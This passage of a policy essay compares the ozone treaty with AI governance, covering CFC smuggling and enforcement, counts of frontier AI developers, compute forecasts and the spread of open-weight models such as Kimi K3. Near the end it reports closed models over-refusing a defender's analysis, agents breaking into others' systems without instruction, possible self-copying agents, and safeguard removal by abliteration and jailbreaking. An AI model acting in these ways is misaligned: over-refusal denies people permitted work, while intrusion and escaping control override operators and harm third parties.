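On this evidence, the small number of producers made the agreement quicker to reach, easier to check and harder to stay out of, but it explains much less about why anyone wanted an agreement. There might well have been no treaty if there had been 15 producers with no prospect of selling substitutes, but governments would probably still have reached one with 100 producers who all expected to profit from the switch, though with more cheating.

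### New factories and smuggled gas

The small group of producers grew. Developing countries could legally expand production during their ten-year grace period, and they had two incentives to do so. The treaty based their eventual limits on consumption from 1995 to 1997, so using more in those years meant a higher limit later. They could also expect the fund to pay for converting whatever they had built. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon factory while it was building others. By 1999 it made 90% of the world's halons.

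The fund's committee refused to pay for projects of this kind and cut off funding for factories built after August 1995. Even so, DeSombre worried in 2000 that the big developing producers might refuse to stop, or charge a great deal for stopping. That mostly did not happen, though the fund did become expensive, with contributions growing from about $850 million in early 1999 to $5 billion by November 2023.

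Smuggling was the other problem of the 1990s. In some American ports, CFCs ranked second only to narcotics among smuggled goods by value, and the industry estimated that up to 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market. Much of the smuggled supply seems to have come from Russia, which had been given extra time to close its factories. Smugglers declared shipments as passing through the United States and then sold them there, or labelled new gas as recycled gas, which was legal and hard to distinguish from new gas.

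The buyers were mainly garages. About nine in ten American cars had air conditioning, and converting an older unit to a new refrigerant cost between $200 and $800. A garage that refilled the old unit with smuggled gas could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. Large companies mostly avoided smuggled gas because it was often impure and could damage expensive equipment.

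DeSombre expected the black market to shrink as old cars were scrapped, since new ones did not need CFCs. The treaty left millions of users alone, and some of them cheated, but they still needed a supplier because their equipment wore out and the gas leaked away.

### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

Production of CFCs was supposed to end everywhere by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. Old refrigerators and foams still leaked CFC-11, one of the two main types, but its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. It estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the movement of air at high altitude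 could account for at most half of the apparent rise.

The measurements also gave some evidence of where the gas came from. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which suggested a northern source. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed the search with frequent readings from a South Korean island and a Japanese island. They compared spikes in CFC-11 with models of where the air had come from. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest might have come from China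 or elsewhere, since many regions have no suitable measuring stations nearby.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, also traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China, as the Stimson Center describes, and the Chinese government acted against violators. In a 2021 follow-up, Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 level.

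Distributed enforcement worked here, but it took about six years from the start of the increase in emissions to its reversal. Foreign scientists could identify the province responsible, but only the Chinese government could close factories there. The ban on trade with outsiders did not apply because China was already a member, and much of the pressure on it seems to have come from publicity. The ozone layer could survive the delay because a few years of extra emissions do small, gradual damage, whereas a restraint that a single breach can defeat would have failed before anyone published a measurement.

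### What would correspond to this in AI

The ozone treaty reached the many users of CFCs by regulating a few producers, and the closest equivalent for AI is a limit on chips. Governments could calculate a country's consumption of advanced chips the way the treaty does for CFCs, as production plus imports minus exports, and withhold chips from countries that refused to join. The limit would have to keep falling, which treaties usually make difficult, but nearly 200 countries have accepted the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, which lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits for everyone.

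Developers who keep their weights private are also in a position like DuPont's. Their customers depend on the developer's computers for every answer, so a government that regulates the developer also reaches its customers. Once a developer publishes the weights, this control is gone, because a downloaded model never needs resupplying the way a car's air conditioner eventually needs more gas. The ozone case therefore supports controlling trainers and chip makers much more than controlling runners.

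The failed plan to ban goods made with CFCs suggests another limit. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to buy access to a forbidden model, but they would find it very hard to refuse every medicine, program or design made with its help. A country outside the agreement could keep selling these products.

AI violations would also be harder to detect. Escaped CFC-11 mixes into the air, where anyone can sample it, including countries that distrust one another. A training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records, electricity use and access to buildings, much of which the suspected violator controls.

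A fund that compensates latecomer countries for closing AI data centres could encourage them to build some first. The members of the ozone treaty dealt with this problem by refusing to fund factories built after a fixed date. An AI fund could set its cutoff date at the start.

The biggest difference may be what the producers stand to lose. Jehn points out that CFCs were one chemical among many for the companies that made them, whereas oil companies would have little left without fossil fuels. A complete halt to advanced AI would put developers closer to the oil companies' position. A cap that let them keep selling today's models, while keeping out cheaper rivals who might build more dangerous ones, would be closer to what DuPont was offered in 1987.

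## How many actors can train advanced AI

As of late 2026, about a dozen companies build AI models at or near the frontier, compared with about fifteen that made CFCs when the ozone hole became known. Probably between 50 and 120 models have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Hundreds of organisations could probably match GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, though nobody seems to have counted them.

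The number of developers near the frontier shows no clear trend. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is growing by about 50% a year, and the number of organisations able to match an old model is probably growing faster.

### Developers at the frontier

Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks the field, counts developers as frontier if they have the most computing power or compete with the best despite having less. It names five large American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

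Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a rough guide for China. Six Chinese companies each released at least two "notable" models in 2025: Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. A model can be notable because it is highly cited by researchers or because it was expensive to train, so some of the six may be further from the frontier than others. The best Chinese models are close to the frontier, however, and the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

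That makes eleven companies in two countries. A few others are borderline cases, such as Mistral in France and LG in South Korea, but *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China. If governments answer for their companies, an agreement on frontier AI currently needs only two parties. Both Barrett's theory and laboratory experiments find that two parties cooperate most easily.

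### Models above a fixed amount of computation

Laws usually set their threshold for advanced AI as an amount of training computation. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A California law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the National Law Review.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass these thresholds. They start with the world's total computing power for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates. One is 3.4 times a year, based on chip production and chip efficiency. The other, which gets a third as much weight, is 6.3 times a year, the rate at which total training computation grew between 2017 and 2023.

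Next, Kumar and Manning assign 40% of the total computation to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this among models of different sizes as developers did in the past, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The largest model gets between 5% and 50%. A program then draws models at random until they use up the computation for each size, and counts those above each threshold. They ran the program 1,000 times.

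| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's predicted range, but this is a weak test because the model was built using data from those same years.

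The first months after publication are a better test of the forecast. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22, which is in line with the forecast for the end of that year. Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, so the figures for 2026 are still forecasts.

The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks less secure. Epoch AI put only two models on that list above this threshold, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 soon brought the total to three, the low end of the forecast range for the end of 2025. Epoch's summary of key findings still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, although the median forecast had two models passing 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

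Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of their leading models or how long training took. But companies also seem to have changed how they use their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says they spend heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a very large run. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. If companies keep choosing better methods over larger runs, fewer models than expected will pass 10^26 FLOP, and those below it will be more capable than the people who set that threshold intended.

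A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives a similar figure of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The agreement adds little support to either forecast, because both extrapolate from Epoch's database and both date from the spring of 2025.

Counting models also overstates the number of actors. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scales, so from 2025 onward they made it less likely that one model would take a large share of the computation, which raises the number of models they forecast. Their forecast is therefore not independent evidence that more companies will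 enter.

In one forecast, the number of new AI models above a fixed threshold of training computation grows, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. More models pass a fixed threshold because the whole field is using more computation, whereas a company has to keep raising its spending to stay near the frontier.

### What it costs to lead and what it costs to catch up

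Woodward and Rogoyski report Epoch's estimates of how fast the cost of training leading AI models has risen. The estimates cover energy and hardware for a model's final training run, counting only the share of the hardware's life that the run uses up. This cost has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and by 3.5 each year since 2020, apparently because spending accelerated after 2020. If that trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion each by 2027.

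*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, or about 2.4 times a year. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown faster than the cost, at roughly five times a year since 2020, because each dollar buys more operations as chips improve.

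A newcomer needs much more money than a single training run costs. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of the leading cluster of chips at $3 billion in 2025 and $20.6 billion in 2028. An established company can use its cluster for other work before and after the run. A newcomer could rent a cluster, but would still have to pay for researchers and failed experiments.

Catching up to an existing capability, by contrast, takes less computation every year. Published estimates of the decline range from a factor of about 3 to 60 a year. The rate makes a large difference to the computation needed to match GPT-4, which Epoch estimates OpenAI trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table gives the computation needed three years later at different rates, and how long the training would take at half speed on the sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

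| Yearly fall in computation | FLOP to match GPT-4 after three years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.8 × 10^23 | 3 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 × 10^22 | 1 month |
| 60 times | 9.7 × 10^19 | 3.4 hours |

The draft treaty's limit on chips would still be a serious obstacle to matching GPT-4 at the lowest rate, but it would be useless at the highest.

The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Ho and colleagues compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, and separated the effect of better methods from that of more computation. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

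The highest estimates come from recent models and scores on broad sets of tests. Researchers take a score that only the best model could reach, then find the model that reached it about a year later with the least computation. This method reflects the most efficient developer rather than a typical one. It also covers the period just after a capability first appears, when developers may still have a lot of waste to remove.

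The two methods also count different things. Besides using better algorithms, a newcomer can use better data and train its model on a stronger model's answers. All of these lower the cost of catching up, so the broader measure is arguably the right one for counting potential violators. But a restraint that kept stronger models from appearing would also remove some of this help.

The estimates are less reliable when a developer keeps its training computation secret, because Epoch then often infers it from test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training computation was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it overestimated the figure for the compute-efficient DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6. Because the method assumes how efficient a model is, its estimates cannot be used to measure efficiency.

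Estimates of training efficiency can also vary with the chosen test, as estimates of the price of using a model do. Epoch finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

Stanford HAI reports that a small model called Olmo 3.1 Think matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (another name for weights). Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so with the same text the smaller model would need about a ninetieth as much. This comparison probably exaggerates the progress, because it covers only some tests and because Grok 4 was an inefficient model if its critics are right.

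It is hard to believe that the cost of training a model to a given capability could fall 60-fold a year for several years. At that rate, a hobbyist with a few chips could have matched GPT-4 in an afternoon or two by 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that reproducing a 2023 model, originally trained for tens of millions of dollars, would cost less than $10 million in 2026. This fits the low end of the range, a threefold yearly fall, much better, since that rate would reduce a $50 million cost to about $2 million from 2023 to 2026. The fall may be far steeper in the first year after a new capability appears.

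### From falling costs to more actors

When the cost of reaching an AI capability falls to a third, the number of actors who can afford it doesn't necessarily triple. Suppose ten actors can afford it today and the cost falls to a third each year. After one year, the number will be 30 if it is inversely proportional to the cost, but only about 17 if it is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost.

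| How the number responds | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversely proportional to cost (exponent 1) | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| With the square root of the saving (exponent ½) | 10 | 17 | 30 | 52 |

Both rows follow the formula 10 × 3^(at), where t is the number of years and a is an exponent describing how budgets are spread across organisations. If ten times as many organisations can spend $10 million as can spend $100 million, a is 1. If only about three times as many can, a is 0.5.

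In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and at about the same time it listed 33 above 10^25. Lowering the compute threshold by a factor of 100 therefore raised the count about tenfold. As a crude estimate, the number of models grows with the square root of the reduction in compute, an exponent of a half.

The true figure is probably higher. Small models often go unnoticed, so Epoch could easily have missed many of them. Large developers also tend to release several models, so there may be more developers per model at the lower level. The counts also include only those who trained a model. Many banks, universities and governments could have paid for one but had no reason to.

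To determine the exponent, researchers would need to count developers rather than models, in the same month and at several levels of cost. They would also need to know how many organisations own or could rent a cluster of each size, and how many of those have people who can use it. Repeating the survey a year later would show whether new actors appeared because costs fell or because budgets grew.

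Existing counts over time cannot show how much cheaper training has increased the number of large-scale models. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* reported 81 such models when GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were the largest known to Epoch, probably in early 2024. Developers in the United States had made 43 of them, those in China 19 and those in Britain 6. The figure of 324 is four times as high, but it includes every model ever released above the threshold, so it would have grown even if training had become no cheaper.

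Growing budgets have kept the number of frontier developers from collapsing. If the cost of leading rises 2.4-fold a year and the exponent is 1, ten actors with fixed budgets should become four after one year and two after the next. But the leading companies' resources grew even faster than that cost. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Several companies can stay near the front as long as investors and customers keep paying, but a loss of confidence could quickly reduce the number.

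### What slows entry

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to Abecassis and colleagues. These shares seem to describe a sample of large clusters. Their figures for the United States, China and the other G7 countries add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, whereas Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million and growing 3.3-fold a year. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski also put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90%, and Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training computation in Epoch's data up to August 2026.

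Ownership within countries is concentrated as well. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A newcomer that wants to rent a very large cluster therefore has few suppliers, and some of them are its competitors.

If everyone outside the United States and China together has a tenth of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, their share is about 1.7 million, roughly what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. According to You's calculation, one million is enough for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-scale training runs. The rest of the world is therefore badly placed to lead, but it has ample computing power to match what the leaders could do in 2023.

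Power and buildings take longer to arrange than money. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion, and new power supplies can take years to arrange. Skilled people are scarce too. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

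Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to developing frontier AI independently, though they say a determined state can always build a model that matches the previous year's frontier. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024, but it relies on American chips and had to accept American conditions to get them.

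Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about states that pool their resources. Germany already has a public supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 each by 2027. Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the two leading ones.

If the European chips were about as fast as H100s and ran at half their peak speed, one of those sites would need about four months to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training used. Europe would then match the largest known training run of 2025 about two years late. Better methods could shorten that delay, but pooling would add one actor near the frontier rather than a dozen.

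### What could speed entry up

Engineers normally train a large model on chips in one building or a few neighbouring ones, because the chips have to exchange results after each small adjustment of the weights. Distant sites can share the work if each trains its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. The sites then exchange much less data and can use slower connections, but training is somewhat less efficient.

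Spreading training across sites doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it does little for an actor who can't afford the chips. It helps a company that can't get enough electricity in one place, or a group of countries that want to combine their computers without moving them. It also helps cheats, because each of forty-eight sites with sixteen H100s would be within Scher and colleagues' limit for unmonitored chips. If the sites could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, using hardware worth roughly $24 million. Inspectors would have to find the connections between the sites or notice that one buyer was behind all of them.

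AI could also do some of the research that now requires scarce experts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If newcomers can buy similar agents, a small, well-funded team may be able to do work that once took a large laboratory.

The same agents could instead widen the gap, because leading companies can run more of them, use them first and keep the best for themselves. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the gaps between countries could grow dramatically as models speed up their own development. Agents may therefore make it easier to copy an older model but harder to catch the leaders, which would increase the difference between the two counts.

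### Does the frontier or the fixed level matter more?

People who expect only a few actors to stay at the frontier can point to the cost of doing so and the concentration of chips. Having few actors would make enforcement easier. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes projects easy for rivals to see, though they add that this could change.

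Their expectation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not strong. Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 notable models trained with more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run, with 11 in the middle case. In the low case, progress is disappointing, so only one or two developers keep up the spending, while in the high case AI is so profitable that many more join in.

Others object to counting only frontier developers, because the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, not on how it ranks against other models. Only a few companies may at first be able to afford a model that could help someone release a pathogen, but its cost would fall a hundredfold in just over four years if it fell threefold each year, in two years if it fell tenfold, and in little more than one if it fell sixtyfold. On this view, having few frontier developers gives governments time to prepare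 but does not keep the capability from spreading.

This argument is persuasive for misuse, but the number of actors who can reach a fixed level of capability is not the only number that matters. Someone who fears that an AI might escape human control needs to know who could build the first such system, which at present is most likely one of about eleven companies. The leaders' experiments also produce many of the methods that others copy, which helps the others catch up. Restraining only the leaders could therefore slow the growth in the number of capable actors as well as delay new dangers.

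Which count is more useful probably depends on how long the restraint has to last. At the start, about eleven companies could break a ban on building anything better than today's best models. If the computation needed kept falling threefold a year and budgets stayed the same, that number would grow to roughly 100 or 900 after four years, depending on which of the illustration's two exponents is used. Governments could concentrate on the leaders during a six-month pause, but for a decade-long ban they would also have to slow the fall in training costs, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better algorithms.

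## How many actors can run advanced AI once weights are public

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Only about a dozen companies could have trained a model that good, but thousands of organisations probably have the hardware to run it.

### A cluster to train, ten chips to run

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common for large models, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten are just enough to hold the weights. An operator needs a few more because the model also uses memory for the text it is working on.

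Training a model takes far more hardware than running one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size would take about 5,000 H100s three months at half their peak speed. That is roughly 500 times as many chips as it takes to run one copy of K3. Training Grok 4 would have taken about 127,000 H100s the same amount of time.

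At 2025 prices, ten H100s cost about $310,000, and H200s cost somewhat more. Many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies could afford that. They would not need permission under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100 and differs mainly in having more memory, so ten H200s would also fall under the limit. A limit designed to stop secret training would therefore still allow many organizations to run one of the world's best models.

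Government rules on chips have the same gap. In November 2026 the United States began to require permission for sales of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) says the aim is to limit the use of American chips to train China's best models. The threshold is about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. That many H200s could run about 33 copies of K3.

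Smaller models need much less hardware. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than thirty new laptops will have a chip with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of roughly 120 billion parameters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

People who want to run a published model do not have to own hardware either. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, and that many do, including Amazon, Microsoft and small specialist firms. If one host refuses a suspicious customer, the customer can go to another. When a developer keeps its weights private, no competitor can offer the same model, so a customer it refuses cannot get access elsewhere.

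### How many runners there are

There seems to be no reliable count of the actors who run open-weight models, but usage figures give some idea of how widely the models have spread. OpenRouter, an American service, passes developers' requests to the models they choose and measures usage in tokens, which are short pieces of text. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Developers who use such a service are probably unusually sensitive to price, so the share in the whole economy may be lower. But OpenRouter's figures also exclude everyone who runs a model on private machines, and those actors matter most for enforcement.

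Download counts would not establish how many actors can run a model, because automated systems fetch the same file many times and one download can supply a whole company. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urge governments to base policy on a detailed understanding of how people deploy these models.

The supply of chips sets a rough upper limit on how many actors can run advanced AI. The roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China could run about 170,000 copies of a model like K3, assuming those chips had as much memory as H200s. Most of these chips are already used for other work, and many are in the same few data centres. Even so, there are probably enough chips for at least thousands of actors to run such a model.

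Lack of skill does not seem to be much of an obstacle. Lawfare reports that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model in June, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on an earlier Kimi model, and Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. None of these organisations could plausibly have trained a leading model from scratch.

### How long leaders keep a capability to themselves

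The number of actors who can run advanced AI depends on how soon someone publishes a model as good as the best private ones. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the open model K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests. The best closed model scored 60, and the previous open leader scored 51. In mid-July, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranked above K3. Customers had access to Fable 5 by early June, so K3 may have trailed by no more than a few months on this index.

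The true lag is probably longer. Companies can keep their best models from the public, as Anthropic did in April when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Models that score well on tests may still be weaker at longer or less familiar tasks, and Moonshot itself says K3 trails the top American models. An overall score also doesn't show when open models will match closed ones at a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network.

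Even a lag of a year would matter a great deal. Suppose three companies can build a model that finds serious flaws in software, and after a year a fourth company matches it and publishes the weights. Only one more company can now train such a model, but the number of actors able to run one has risen from three to perhaps several thousand in a day, which leaves no time to adjust the rules.

The lag also depends on the number of developers, because the first one to publish ends it. Suppose each developer near the frontier would publish a model with a given capability after a delay drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 24 months. The average wait for the first release is then 12 months with one developer, four with five, and two with eleven. This is the unilateralist's curse again, where a few extra developers can greatly shorten the time before everyone can run such a model.

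All of this assumes that companies keep releasing weights. Training a model near the frontier is expensive, and a company that gives the model away has to earn the money back some other way. If Moonshot, Alibaba and a few others stopped publishing, open models could go from months behind the frontier to years behind, even without a treaty.

### Theft and imitation

A model can also spread without its developer's consent. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on a consumer hard drive and take about three hours to copy at a billion bits a second. Leading companies guard their weights, but a hostile government could still get them through an employee or a break-in.

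Theft usually gives a model to fewer actors than publication does. A government that stole a rival's best model would want to keep it secret, because publishing it would give everyone else the same advantage. A criminal or an activist might publish it. An agreement among a few powers would need good security at every leading company, because a single theft followed by publication would have the same result as a deliberate release.

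Distillation, the other route, copies a model's behavior rather than its weights. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The developer still needs its own chips and usually a decent model to start from, so distillation mainly helps those who train models. It increases the number of actors who can run advanced AI only if the developer publishes the resulting model.

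Officials, companies and researchers disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July the administration accused Moonshot in particular. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible (GZERO Media, *Open vs. closed*, 2026). In October Anthropic said it had found distillation attempts on an industrial scale (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

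The companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in them and are not always consistent. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, then later signed an industry letter defending distillation as an ordinary technique.

A pause by the leading developers would also slow their followers if open models depend heavily on answers from the leaders' models. If Chinese developers would have made similar progress without those answers, a pause would mostly let them catch up. Developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, but customers still receive answers that they can use to train another model. Only a model restricted to a few users is fairly safe from distillation.

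### Why nobody can take a model back

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The government later reversed its decision. The order took effect quickly because the weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled.

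K3 has no such switch. Moonshot could remove the file from its page, and large sharing sites could delete their copies, which would stop casual users from downloading it. But anyone who already had a copy could keep it or pass it on. If 10,000 people held one and each had a 99.9% chance of deleting it on request, the chance of every copy being deleted would be about 1 in 22,000.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can edit them to remove this safeguard. One way to do this is called abliteration. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard says every open-weight model has an abliterated version. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 results for the word. Many of these are probably variants of the same small models,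 so the figure is better evidence of how easy the method is than of how much danger it has caused.

Mindgard also spent a week bypassing an earlier Kimi model's safeguards without editing its weights. The model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, and its report does not establish whether the instructions would work or went beyond information available in a library. Closed models can have similar weaknesses, but their developers can fix them for all users once someone reports them, while the developer of an open model can fix only the next version.

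A published model can also become more capable as other people give it better tools or train it further on specialised data. Tests on the day of release may therefore underestimate what it will eventually be able to do.

### AI systems as actors

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems.

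One reason to count AI agents as capable actors in their own right is that an agreement deters a government by threatening its trade or reputation, and an agent that breaks a rule while pursuing its task has neither. One owner can also run many agents at once, so counting only owners may badly underestimate how many things could go wrong.

Counting every agent would create worse problems, though. The number would change by the minute, and a thousand copies of one model would not be independent decision-makers, because they share the same weights and will tend to make the same mistakes. Every agent also runs on chips that somebody owns, and inspectors can find an owner much more easily than a running program.

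It is probably better to treat an agent's unprompted act as an accidental breach by its operator. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of breaking into another system. If their errors are independent, the company has about a 31% chance of at least one such incident in a year, even if nobody there intends one. Agents thus raise the chance that a given actor breaches a restraint, rather than the number of actors. Holding operators responsible also gives them a reason to supervise their agents.

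The exception would be an agent that copied itself to machines its operator did not control and kept itself running there. Punishing the operator would not stop it. Open weights make such copying easier in one respect, because an agent built on a published model would not have to steal its own weights.

### Which restraints survive publication

Publishing a model does much more damage to some restraints than to others.

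| Restraint | Who could break it | What published weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of new training runs | Trainers | Little, since published weights supply no chips |
| Ban on publishing models above some capability | Developers who have such models | Nothing for future models, but the ban is useless for those already published |
| Rules for companies that use AI openly in their business | Known firms | Little, because regulators can inspect them |
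| Ban on private use of a model for dangerous tasks | Anyone with the hardware | Developers can no longer prevent violations |

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the chips needed for large training runs. Someone running K3 on ten chips cannot use them to train its successor in any reasonable time. Ten H100s at half speed would need more than a century to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

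A cap on training computation should count the computation that went into the original model as well as any further training. Published weights give a newcomer a strong starting point, and a short period of further training can add new abilities. If the cap counted only the new computation, a company could improve K3 in a small, legal training run and end up with a model the cap was supposed to prevent.

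Enforcing rules on how a model is used depends on someone seeing that use. In the autumn Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It noticed because every request passed through its own computers, and it banned the accounts. Moonshot cannot see what people ask K3 to do when they run a copy on their own computers.

Laws against dangerous uses would still help, since the police could investigate a cyberattack or a poisoning and punish whoever was responsible, but only after the harm was done. Governments could also control other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory supplies. For a use that could kill very large numbers of people, neither measure fully substitutes for preventing the attacker from getting the model.

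Governments can therefore answer to one another for large training runs on their territory, but not for every downloaded file.

### The case for openness

Many people who know all this still want companies to publish weights. Their best argument is that defenders need capable models that nobody can withhold. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed Claude models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

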